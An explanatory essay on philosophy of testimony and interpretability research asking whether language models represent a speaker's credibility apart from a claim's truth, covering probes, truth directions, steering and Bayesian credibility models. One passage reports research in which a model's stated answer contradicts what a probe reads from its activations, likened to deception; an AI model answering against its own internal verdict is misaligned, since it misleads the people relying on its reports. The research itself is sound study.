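# Whether language models represent speaker credibility separately from the facts asserted

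## What is true, what a speaker believes and how reliable the speaker is

A listener can ask whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and how often the speaker is right about such matters. Philosophers discuss these questions under the heading of testimony. The same questions arise for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from text that nearly always has a speaker, whether a reporter, a forum user or a character in a novel. Since about 2022, researchers have looked inside these models for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. It is harder to tell whether such a signal represents the facts, somebody's belief about them or the reliability of the source, because in most text true statements tend to come from reliable speakers who believe them.

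Suppose Dana has answered twenty questions about opening hours and got nineteen right. She now says the museum opens at nine, when it opens at ten. Her claim is false, but we learn little about Dana from that alone. She may have read last winter's leaflet and made an honest mistake, or she may have seen the notice on the door and be lying to get her flatmate out of the house early. A lie can also turn out to be true. Dana may say nine to mislead, thinking the museum opens at ten, without knowing that it moved its opening to nine that morning. And if she had got only four of the twenty questions right, she could still guess nine, convince herself of it and be right.

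| Case (Dana always says nine) | Museum opens at | Dana thinks it opens at | Dana's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | nine | nine | 19 of 20 |
| Honest mistake | ten | nine | 19 of 20 |
| Lie | ten | ten | 19 of 20 |
| Lie that happens to be true | nine | ten | 19 of 20 |
| Lucky guess | nine | nine | 4 of 20 |

Compared with the plain case, the honest mistake changes only the facts, the lie that comes true changes only Dana's belief, and the lucky guess changes only her record. The ordinary lie changes both the facts and her belief, so it is poorly suited to telling the two apart.

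Dana's reliability is how often her claims of this kind are true, here 95 per cent. Her credibility is a listener's estimate of that figure, and the estimate may be wrong. It covers both her competence (whether she knows the matter) and her sincerity (whether she says what she believes). Neither figure settles whether a particular claim is true. A visitor who knows only Dana's record might be 95 per cent confident that nine o'clock is correct. If the visitor then finds the door locked and a notice that gives ten o'clock, that confidence falls to almost zero, while Dana's record falls only from 19 of 20 to 19 of 21, or about 90 per cent.

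### The model as listener

A language model is in the visitor's position when it reads a text that gives Dana's record, her claim and the notice on the door. A good reader of this text concludes that the museum opens at ten and also keeps track of Dana's belief that it opens at nine. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes test stories built on this contrast, in which a belief can be right from the main character's perspective but wrong from a "God's-eye view".

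The model's own verdict is its default belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently as its ordinary assistant self when it has no incentive to say otherwise. An attributed belief is what Dana thinks, according to the model's reading of the text. The word "belief" is contentious here, and the definition of default belief requires only stable answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets a stricter standard for calling something inside a model belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, and coherent, so that rewording a statement doesn't change it and negating the statement reverses it. It should also take the same form across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output.

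A model's verdict can also differ from the facts. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no verdict on it. They therefore propose three possible verdicts: true, false and neither. Dana's museum is invented, so "neither" is the only sensible verdict on its hours before anyone in the text speaks.

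The model's answers are harder to interpret when it takes on Dana's persona. It then outputs "nine", and that answer alone doesn't show whether the model no longer represents the facts correctly or is only producing what Dana would say. This ambiguity is a reason to examine the model's internal representations.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. Each layer adds its results to the list it received:

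new list = old list + what attention adds + what the small network adds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes this running total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The numbers in the total are the model's activations. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 4,096 of them for every token at every layer.

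The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the last token's activations in the last layer. After "The museum opens at", the words "nine" and "ten" should get fairly high probabilities and "banana" a very low one. Information elsewhere in the text can affect this prediction only if it reaches those final activations. Because information only travels forward through the text, the activations at Dana's word "nine" can reflect her record only if the text gives it beforehand. Experimenters who look for credibility in the activations at the claim therefore need to account for the order of the sentences.

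### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a separate, simple classifier that receives activations and nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to working out from a brain scan whether a person who is contemplating a claim believes it. The experimenter runs many labelled claims through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits a formula:

score = w · h + b

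Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the products and b. Training adjusts the weights so that claims labeled "true" score high and claims labeled "false" score low. A quicker method, which needs no training, sets w to the average activations on true claims minus the average on false ones. Either way, w defines a direction in the space of possible activations. If true and false claims separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction.

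The experimenter then scores claims that were not used to train the probe. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, then five of the six pairs of a true and a false claim are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value of 0 means that the probe separates true claims from false ones perfectly but scores every false claim higher.

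The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one may learn to compute the property from partial information. As a check, the experimenter can train the same kind of probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues note that if it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the property. A probe's score also does not measure the model's degree of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 may reflect the model's lack of a settled judgment or the probe's inability to detect one.

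When a model is asked directly, its answer may differ from the probe's. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of mismatch. The model may answer confidently where the probe is unsure, each may be more accurate on different questions, or both may be confident and contradict each other, with the probe right. Only the third kind resembles deception, and even then the paper keeps the word in quotation marks, since human deception involves modelling someone else's mind.

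### Why honest, well-informed speakers make poor training data

An experimenter who wants to train a truth probe might reasonably gather claims from people who know their subject and have no reason to mislead. Each person hears a statement and affirms or denies it. The upper half of the table below shows this training set, and the lower half shows the Dana cases.

| Statement and speaker | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does a credible speaker vouch for it? | Probe score |
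|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library closes at six" (librarian affirms) | yes | yes | yes | +3 |
| "The pool opens at five" (lifeguard denies) | no | no | no | −3 |
| "The bakery sells rye bread" (baker affirms) | yes | yes | yes | +3 |
| "The last tram leaves at ten" (driver denies) | no | no | no | −3 |
| Dana's honest mistake | no | yes | yes | +1 |
| Dana's lie | no | no | yes | −1 |
| Dana's lie that happens to be true | yes | no | yes | +1 |
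| Dana's lucky guess | yes | yes | no | +1 |

In the training set, the three yes-or-no columns for truth, belief and credibility are identical. Training uses only activations and labels, so it produces the same probe whichever property the experimenter intends the labels to represent. Because the properties are confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data, a probe trained on one may have learned another.

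The scores come from a toy model whose activations are three numbers, one per property, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The training claims sit at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Both recipes for w therefore weight the three numbers equally, and the score is their sum, up to scale. If a positive score counts as "true", the probe correctly classifies every training claim and both of Dana's lies. It misclassifies the honest mistake, an error that an experimenter who tested it only on lies would miss.

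If the toy model instead writes belief three times as strongly, as +3 or −3, the training claims move to (1, 3, 1) and (−1, −3, −1), and the weights follow in the proportion 1 : 3 : 1. Belief now contributes 9 points either way and the other two properties 1 each, so belief decides every case. The experimenter's "truth probe" still has a perfect training score, but it detects belief. Which property a probe picks up from confounded data therefore depends on which one the model writes most strongly, not on what the labels are called.

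A probe also can't learn to detect Dana's credibility as a speaker, apart from any one claim, because every speaker in the training set is credible. Taking true claims from good sources and false ones from bad sources would again make credibility vary with truth.

Real data sets have the same problem, and its cause is hard to remove. Training needs claims whose truth nobody disputes, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that such claims also tend to share other properties with truth, such as being easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners or accepted by scientists. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe can even seem to detect a concept that the activations lack, if they contain something that correlates with it. The remedy is to include cases like Dana's, in which the properties differ. If two properties coincide in every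 example, no method can separate them without further assumptions, but Mueller, Lee and colleagues note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) that in theory a couple of exceptions can be enough.

### Changing the activations

Even a probe without confounds doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as the main gap in the method. The probe might find information that no later layer uses. To find out, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

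An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, copies part of the activations from one input into another. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such methods, illustrates this with cities. While the model completes "Paris is in the continent of", the experimenter replaces one part of its activations with the values that part takes on "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes from Europe to Asia, that part carries the continent. The experimenter then makes the same swap during "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French; if it changes to Japanese, the part carries more than the continent. To apply this to Dana, one would write two texts that differ only in her record, 19 of 20 in one and 4 of 20 in the other. One would then copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds her credibility from one text into the other and ask the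 model when a visitor should turn up.

Steering is cruder. The experimenter picks a direction v, often a probe's weights or a difference of averages, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

steered activations = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push along v. An interchange inserts values that the model reaches on some real text, but a strong push along v can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Odd behaviour in such a state is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

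### Three tests of separateness

With these tools one can check whether a model represents two properties separately. There are three tests, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Readability: a probe can read each property off the activations.
2. Dissociation: each can still be read when the two properties disagree.
3. Isolation: changing one of them internally changes the answers that depend on it and leaves the other's effects alone.

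The toy probe above passes readability but fails dissociation at Dana's honest mistake. To score isolation, Huang and colleagues measure how often a swap changes the answer it should change and how often it leaves the other answers unchanged, then average the two rates. A given model may not be able to get a perfect score, because it may tie the two properties together, and they regard that as a finding too. Passing the first two tests does not guarantee passing isolation, since two properties can be separately readable and still change together under steering. Mueller and colleagues therefore insist on comparing the model's output before and after an intervention.

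Credibility is harder to isolate than continents and languages because it should sometimes affect the model's answer. When Dana's word is the only evidence, a swap that lowers her credibility should move the answer away from nine. Testing isolation requires questions whose answers shouldn't depend on her record. If the text includes the notice, for example, the museum opens at ten regardless of Dana's credibility. It is harder to use the question of when Dana thinks the museum opens, because the answer should stay at nine if the swap makes her look ill-informed but may reasonably change if it makes her look like a liar. A record of 4 out of 20 fits either reading on its own, so the two texts have to include the reason she was wrong so often.

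## How a listener should weigh a speaker's word

A visitor outside a museum asks a stranger what a ticket costs, and the stranger says entry is free today. Most people would go in expecting not to pay, even though they have no record of the stranger's accuracy like Dana's nineteen correct answers out of twenty. Philosophers disagree about whether such trust needs evidence, and under each view the listener has something different to keep track of.

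### Evidence, default trust and assurance

David Hume thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what other people report (quoted in Gelfert's 2018 encyclopedia article *Testimony*). Philosophers trace back to him the view called reductionism, which reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a reductionist listener needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The listener must also have no outstanding reason to doubt the claim. In the simplest version, the positive reason is that most of what people say is true, so a friend who says he has a puppy probably has one. A listener who reasons this way only needs to know how often people's statements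 are true.

C. A. J. Coady, whose *Testimony* (1992) revived the subject, objected that nobody could work out this figure unaided. To check what Alice says, we often have to ask Bill, and to check Bill, we have to ask Carly. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of history or medicine in person either. Elizabeth Fricker objected that the figure would be of little use even if we had it, because reliability varies so much by subject. People are usually right about which music they like and much less often about politics.

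Fricker therefore requires listeners to have reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. On her account, they monitor speakers for signs of ignorance or dishonesty and in effect keep a separate estimate of credibility for each speaker and subject. Critics reply with cases like the stranger at the museum. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel seems right to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Tim Kenyon has defended Fricker's side by arguing that the situation can supply evidence. For instance, the stranger at the museum has nothing to sell, and the listener would discover a lie within a minute at the ticket desk.

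A more worrying objection is that people are bad at monitoring. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) reviews research on lie detection and concludes that even trained observers have trouble spotting lies from a speaker's manner, even when the speaker is three years old. This is a good reason not to judge sincerity by faces and voices. But Fricker's listener can still use a speaker's record and motives, which the lie-detection studies don't address.

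Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, gave the opposite answer. He thought that humans have two matching dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell them, and that they are entitled to rely on both. Coady defends default trust by arguing that words could hardly have acquired shared meanings if most statements made with them had been false. At most, this argument shows that statements in general are mostly true. Fricker found that single figure too coarse, and it gives a buyer no particular reason to trust a used-car dealer.

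Reid and Coady hold that a listener need not estimate the speaker's reliability, only notice reasons to doubt. Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, tests this view with a thought experiment in which visiting aliens drop a notebook in the street. The notebook, written in what looks like English, reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A finder has no reason either to doubt or to believe the report, and believing it seems rash. Some defenders of default trust answer that a listener must also stay alert for warning signs, which brings their view close to Fricker's. As Sperber and colleagues point out, people who examine claims only when circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances.

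Richard Moran and other defenders of the "assurance view" think that treating a speaker's word as evidence leaves out the relationship between speaker and listener. Someone who tells you that the ice cream shop is open is vouching for that claim and inviting you to trust them. A fingerprint in the shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not they meant to leave it, but a speaker can only give an assurance intentionally. On this view, a listener therefore has to keep track of who told whom, and whether the speaker was vouching for the claim or merely uttering it.

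Lackey replies with the example of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the shop is open and knows as much about your friend as you do. Only you have received an assurance, yet your belief seems no better founded than hers. If the shop turns out to be shut, you have a grievance that Evelyn lacks, but it concerns what your friend owes you, not whether the shop is open. Language models learn mostly as Evelyn does, from text addressed to someone else, so the assurance view is of little use in their case.

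### A teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson

A speaker can be reliable about something she doesn't believe, though belief and reliability usually go together. *On Testimony and Transmission*, by Carter and Nickel, quotes in full a case that Lackey devised to show this. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade, believes in creationism on faith but readily admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence supports, so she consults good sources, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey concludes that they now know something their teacher doesn't believe.

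Stella knows the evidence, so she is competent. She isn't sincere on this subject, but her statements are still reliable. A listener should look at how she prepares her lessons to predict whether her next sentence about fossils will be true, and at her faith to predict what she would say about human origins at church.

One might reply that this is not ordinary testimony. Carter and Nickel give an example of testimony that isn't ordinary. Rupert has laryngitis, so he gets his eight-year-old son Ian to phone the internet provider and repeat the instructions aloud. Rupert fixes his connection, though Ian doesn't understand the instructions and acts more or less like an answering machine. Stella, by contrast, understands the evidence and endorses the conclusion as an expert. Sebastian Kletzl suggests that her sentences carry a silent "according to the biologists", much as a lecturer on Plato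 may state Plato's claims without adding "Plato says" each time. Carter and Nickel answer that children in a science lesson take the sentence to be about human beings, and that Stella knows this and does nothing to qualify it.

Faulkner (2009), reviewing Lackey's 2008 book *Learning from Words*, accepts that the children gain knowledge but argues that its source is other people who know, to whom Stella connects them. Carter and Nickel therefore built a case in which nobody in the chain believes the claim. A physicist whose religion rules out a certain particle looks for it, expecting to find nothing, and observes it. Two referees of the same faith repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result. Tyler Burge holds that in such cases the knowledge belongs to the chain of people as a whole. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic, since a scientific instrument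 that displays its reading in plain English can give its user knowledge without having any itself.

These replies concern whether the children's knowledge counts as "testimonial". They are not objections to the claims that Stella's statements are reliable and that she disbelieves them. Faulkner draws a similar distinction in another of Lackey's cases. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake each kind of animal for another, and surgery has since made her misreport what she thinks she sees in a way that exactly cancels the error. Her beliefs about these animals are always false, but her reports, which she takes to be false, are always true. Faulkner grants that one could learn from Bertha as one learns from a thermometer, and denies only that this is a central case of testimony. That objection doesn't matter to a listener who just wants to know which animal is there.

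The more direct challenge is that Stella may believe in evolution after all. In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri gave a shortened version of the story to 150 US residents, and 81 per cent agreed at least somewhat that Stella believes, knows or recognises that modern humans evolved. Each participant saw only one of the three verbs. Turri had removed the line stating that she neither believes nor knows it, to see how people naturally read the case. The question also contained the phrase "at least on some level", which probably raised agreement. In a similar case, about a doctor whose grief has shaken his confidence in vaccines, 89 per cent agreed when the question included that phrase, and 73 per cent agreed in a second experiment without it. So Stella's disbelief is less clear-cut than Lackey assumes. But most people's reading of an altered story can't show that the original is impossible, and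 Bertha's case doesn't depend on Stella's.

Turri also asks who is making the doctor's assertion, since people often speak for an institution. If Stella speaks for her school, or for biology, then the institution is the source with the good record, and her private beliefs hardly matter. A listener has to decide who is making a claim before estimating how reliable that source is.

Zimmerman (2008), in another review of *Learning from Words*, accepts the case of Stella but thinks listeners should still care what speakers believe. Liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people who conscientiously teach what they don't believe, so a speaker's disbelief is normally a good reason for doubt. Belief is therefore useful evidence of reliability, though the two are different. A listener who had met only ordinary speakers would face the same confounding problem as a probe.

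A speaker can also seem credible without being reliable even when everyone is sincere. In another of Lackey's cases, Fred rightly trusts Helen, who tells him that Pauline is an expert on birds. Pauline is not an expert, so Fred's high estimate of her is reasonable but wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses whether a listener needs beliefs about the speaker's reliability or whether the speaker's actual reliability is enough. Lackey requires both that the listener have some positive reasons and that the speaker be reliable, so Fred's case meets only the first condition.

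### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

Sperber and colleagues describe what listeners actually do, rather than what they ought to do. They propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. On their account, vigilance supports trust, much as pedestrians in a crowded street can trust one another not to collide because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

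Vigilance towards the source involves judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent. A benevolent speaker intends to share what she knows with this audience. Benevolence is close to sincerity, but it can change with the listener and the situation. An expert on Japanese prints deserves less trust when she describes a print she is trying to sell. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and people often rely on general impressions instead. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they saw either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73, so people form these impressions almost at once, though the correlation doesn't show whether the impressions are accurate.

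Vigilance towards the content means comparing a claim with what the listener already believes. A listener can accept a logical proof, or reject the spoken sentence "I am mute", regardless of who the speaker is. Most claims fall between these extremes, and the difficult ones contradict something the listener believes. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, the listener can reject the claim. If Gil looks about 22 and says he is 29, the listener should believe him, since Gil ought to know. But if Lucy, whom the listener trusts, says that Gil must be in his early thirties, the listener has to trust either Lucy or their own eyes less, and it isn't obvious which.

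Some psychologists have argued that people accept claims first and check them afterwards, if at all, which would support Reid's view as a description of human psychology. Daniel Gilbert's team showed participants statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during a "false" signal, participants tended to remember the statement as true. However, the participants had no use for Hopi vocabulary. Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues take this to mean that Gilbert's participants had no reason to make the effort to check.

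Research with young children helps to separate the parts of vigilance. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, children as young as three preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. In the second, the children heard a statement from someone described as a liar, and they showed that they understood it to be false only from the age of four. In the third, the children were told instead that the speaker meant to deceive them. The ability to recognise the lie again appeared at around four, and it kept improving through the fifth and sixth years of life.

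Three-year-olds can rate speakers and choose between them before they can use those ratings to work out that a statement is false. To do that, a child needs a low opinion of the speaker and must also understand that the speaker believes one thing and wants the child to believe another.

### Two estimates from one report

When a fairly trusted speaker says something surprising, as Lucy does about Gil's age, the listener can use probability theory to work out how far to revise their opinions of the speaker and the claim. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) proposed a simple model of this. Let H be the claim that entry to the museum is free today. Before the stranger speaks, the visitor gives H a probability h and gives the stranger a probability r of being reliable, treating the two as independent. A reliable stranger reports H if and only if it is true. An unreliable one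 reports H with probability a, whether or not it is true. In this model, the visitor's estimate of the stranger's credibility is the probability that the stranger is reliable.

If H is true, the report can come from a reliable stranger or from an unreliable one who happens to say it. If H is false, only an unreliable stranger will make it:

P(report given H) = r + (1 − r)a

P(report given not-H) = (1 − r)a

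Weighting these by h and 1 − h gives the overall probability of hearing the report:

P(report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a = hr + (1 − r)a

Bayes' rule then divides the probability that H is true and the visitor hears the report by the probability of hearing it at all. The same step works for the stranger's reliability, where the top line is just hr, because a reliable stranger makes the report only when H is true:

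P(H given report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(reliable given report) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose that the museum is free one day in ten (h = 0.1), that the stranger is as likely to be reliable as not (r = 0.5), and that an unreliable stranger says "free" half the time (a = 0.5). In 1,000 such encounters, the visitor would hear "free" this often:

| | Entry is free (100 encounters) | Entry is not free (900 encounters) |
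|---|---|---|
| Reliable stranger says "free" | 50 of 50 | 0 of 450 |
| Unreliable stranger says "free" | 25 of 50 | 225 of 450 |

The claim that entry is free is true in 75 of these 300 reports, so the visitor's belief in H should rise from 0.10 to 0.25. Only 50 of the 300 come from reliable strangers, so the stranger's credibility should fall from 0.50 to 0.17. Credibility falls even though the claim becomes more likely, because most of the people who make it are unreliable. Reliable strangers seldom say that entry is free, since it seldom is, while unreliable ones say so half the time.

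With these formulas a report raises belief in H whenever H was uncertain and the stranger had some chance of being reliable. Credibility rises only if h is greater than a, that is, if the claim was likelier to be true than an unreliable stranger was to make it. With r and a still at 0.5:

| Belief in H before the report | Belief in H after | Credibility after (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
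| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The model is crude because it assumes that reliable sources never make mistakes and that unreliable ones are at worst uninformative. It leaves out consistent liars, whose statements carry information once the listener knows to reverse them. If being unreliable instead meant saying "free" exactly when entry isn't free, the same report from the stranger in the example would leave belief in H at 0.10 and cut the stranger's credibility to 0.10. The formulas omit what the speaker believes, so Stella would count as a reliable source, and the model can't distinguish Dana's honest mistake from her lie. A listener who cares about that difference also needs to estimate what the speaker believes.

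Even so, the model shows how the two estimates are connected. If the stranger is reliable, H is certainly true. If not, the report is worthless and H keeps its old probability. So, writing c for the stranger's credibility after the report:

P(H given report) = c + (1 − c)h

In the example, c is 1/6, so belief in H is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.25. Evidence about the claim therefore also changes the estimate of the stranger's credibility. If a second stranger, equally likely to be reliable, independently says that entry is free, belief in H rises to 0.50. The first stranger's credibility recovers from 0.17 to 0.33, even though they have said nothing more.

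A listener still needs to track a speaker's credibility separately from her own belief in the claim. Suppose a second visitor, at a museum that is free one day in four, hears "free" from someone she knows to be guessing. Her belief in free entry stays at 0.25, the same as the first visitor's after the report, but her informant's credibility is zero, while the first informant's is 0.17. If each informant then says that the café is open, which both visitors had thought as likely as not, the first visitor's belief should rise to 0.58, with a still at 0.5, and the second's shouldn't change. A sign at the ticket desk confirming that entry is free should make both visitors sure of it. It should also raise the first informant's credibility to 0.67, since 50 of the 75 true reports come from reliable strangers, but leave the guesser's at zero. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues,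 2026) adds a running estimate of credibility to AI agents, which could tell harmful advice from good when asked but were still swayed by it.

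## Whether models have an internal signal for truth

The closest thing researchers have found in language models to a listener's belief in a claim is the truth direction, a direction in a model's activations along which true and false statements separate. It is unclear whether a statement's position along this direction reflects the facts, the model's own judgment, common opinion or just how likely the wording is.

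### How researchers found truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) worked with three sizes of Llama 2 and wrote sets of short, undisputed statements. One set places cities in countries, another translates Spanish words and a third compares numbers. To find where a model might store a statement's truth, they took the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the true claim that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing the activations at the city's name changed the model's answer, as one would expect, but so did replacing those around the final full stop. The activations at the full stop also formed visibly separate groups for true and false statements.

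A probe that works on statements about cities may only have learned something about cities, so the important test was whether probes transferred to other subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" versions correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about what Spanish words mean. Knowing which numbers are larger doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the two sets of statements must share some feature that correlates with truth.

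Marks and Tegmark then steered the models' judgement of Spanish translations along the difference between the average activations for true and false city statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.85 when they pushed false statements towards true and 0.97 when they pushed true statements towards false. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, produced a direction that classified the Spanish statements about equally well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. A direction that classifies statements well is therefore not always one that the model relies on.

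Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that earlier truth probes failed in basic ways, for instance on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced these failures to a second direction. True statements always lie on the same side along the general direction, but along the second, which is sensitive to polarity, true and false statements swap sides when they contain "not". Using both directions, their classifier told simple true and false statements apart with 94 per cent accuracy.

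A toy model shows how the second direction misleads a probe. Suppose a true affirmative statement has activations (g, s) and a true negated one (g, −s), and that false statements have the same values with both signs reversed. A difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements gets weights in the proportion g : s, so it gives these scores:

true affirmative statement: g² + s²

true negated statement: g² − s²

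If s is larger than g, every true negated statement scores below every false one, so the AUROC on negated statements is 0. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, s cancels out of the averages, leaving only the general direction.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified affirmative statements almost perfectly, but they labelled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent, and after that the general direction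 explained more. The two-directional picture therefore describes a stage in the model's processing, and a probe's results depend as much on its layer as on its training data.

### Wording, facts and the model's own verdict

"Bulls hate the colour red" is false, because bulls react to the movement of the cape, but many people believe it and its wording is likely. A signal for factual truth would mark the sentence as false, and so would a signal for the model's verdict if the model had learned in training that the claim is wrong. A signal for common opinion or likely wording would mark it as true. These signals nearly always agree on statements about which country a city is in, so such statements can't be used to tell them apart.

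The evidence is strongest against the explanation that truth probes merely detect likely wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country to which Llama 2 70B assigns the highest probability is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth probes still worked on the negated Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely last words in text that states no facts. These probes did worse than chance on data where the likelier statements tend to be false. But steering with the likelihood direction worked surprisingly well, with an effect of 0.70 from false to true in the 13-billion-parameter model. They tested steering only on affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, so wording may explain more of the steering results than of the probes' accuracy.

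A model can't represent a fact it has no way of working out, so on hard questions its verdict on a statement can differ from the fact. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on such five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but probes trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had likewise found that truth directions carry over better to simple logical variants of a statement than to question-answering benchmarks. These results fit a signal for what the model has worked out by the end of the sentence better than a signal for the facts. But the harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer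 the questions when asked.

Claims about invented things also help separate facts from a model's verdicts, because the model can have no verdict on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up places, medicines and words for sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these sentences as true or false. The researchers therefore trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", which together sorted the three kinds much better. Steering along the "true" probe's direction also changed the probability of correct continuations more than that of random ones.

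They conclude that "neither" has a signal of its own, and that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites, because their "true" and "false" directions aren't exactly opposite. The first conclusion is well supported for invented names, though a probe could be detecting the unfamiliar name rather than the lack of a verdict. The second depends on how they trained the probes. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −1.5). The same calculation for false statements gives (−1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to the first direction. Including a third group can therefore be enough to stop the two directions from being opposite.

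### A probe that found Alice's opinion

Common opinion is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark concede that with uncontroversial statements they can't tell truth from what people commonly believe. One might hope to avoid the problem by training a probe without any human labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Collin Burns and colleagues, gives the model each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers, and looks for a probe whose two outputs behave like probabilities. If p and q are the outputs for the two versions, training minimises

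(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when p and q add up to one, and the second when one of them is close to zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that tracks it can make both terms zero. For example, a probe on film reviews could output p = 1 and q = 0 when a review mentions a dog, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it doesn't. Both terms would be zero, though mentioning a dog has nothing to do with whether a review is favourable.

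An experiment tested which property unsupervised probes find in practice. It used film reviews with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" added at random, and gave them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The model still represented the review's actual sentiment, since its activations formed smaller groups by that sentiment. Logistic regression with correct labels also worked well in all the experiments. The unsupervised methods had picked up the most prominent feature, and they did the same when the added words were "Banana" and "Shed".

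The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Her opinion, common opinion and a credible source's answer were the same in every example, so the experiment can't show which of them the probe found. A prompt that described Alice as usually wrong would have helped to separate her opinion from a credible source's answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may simply have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

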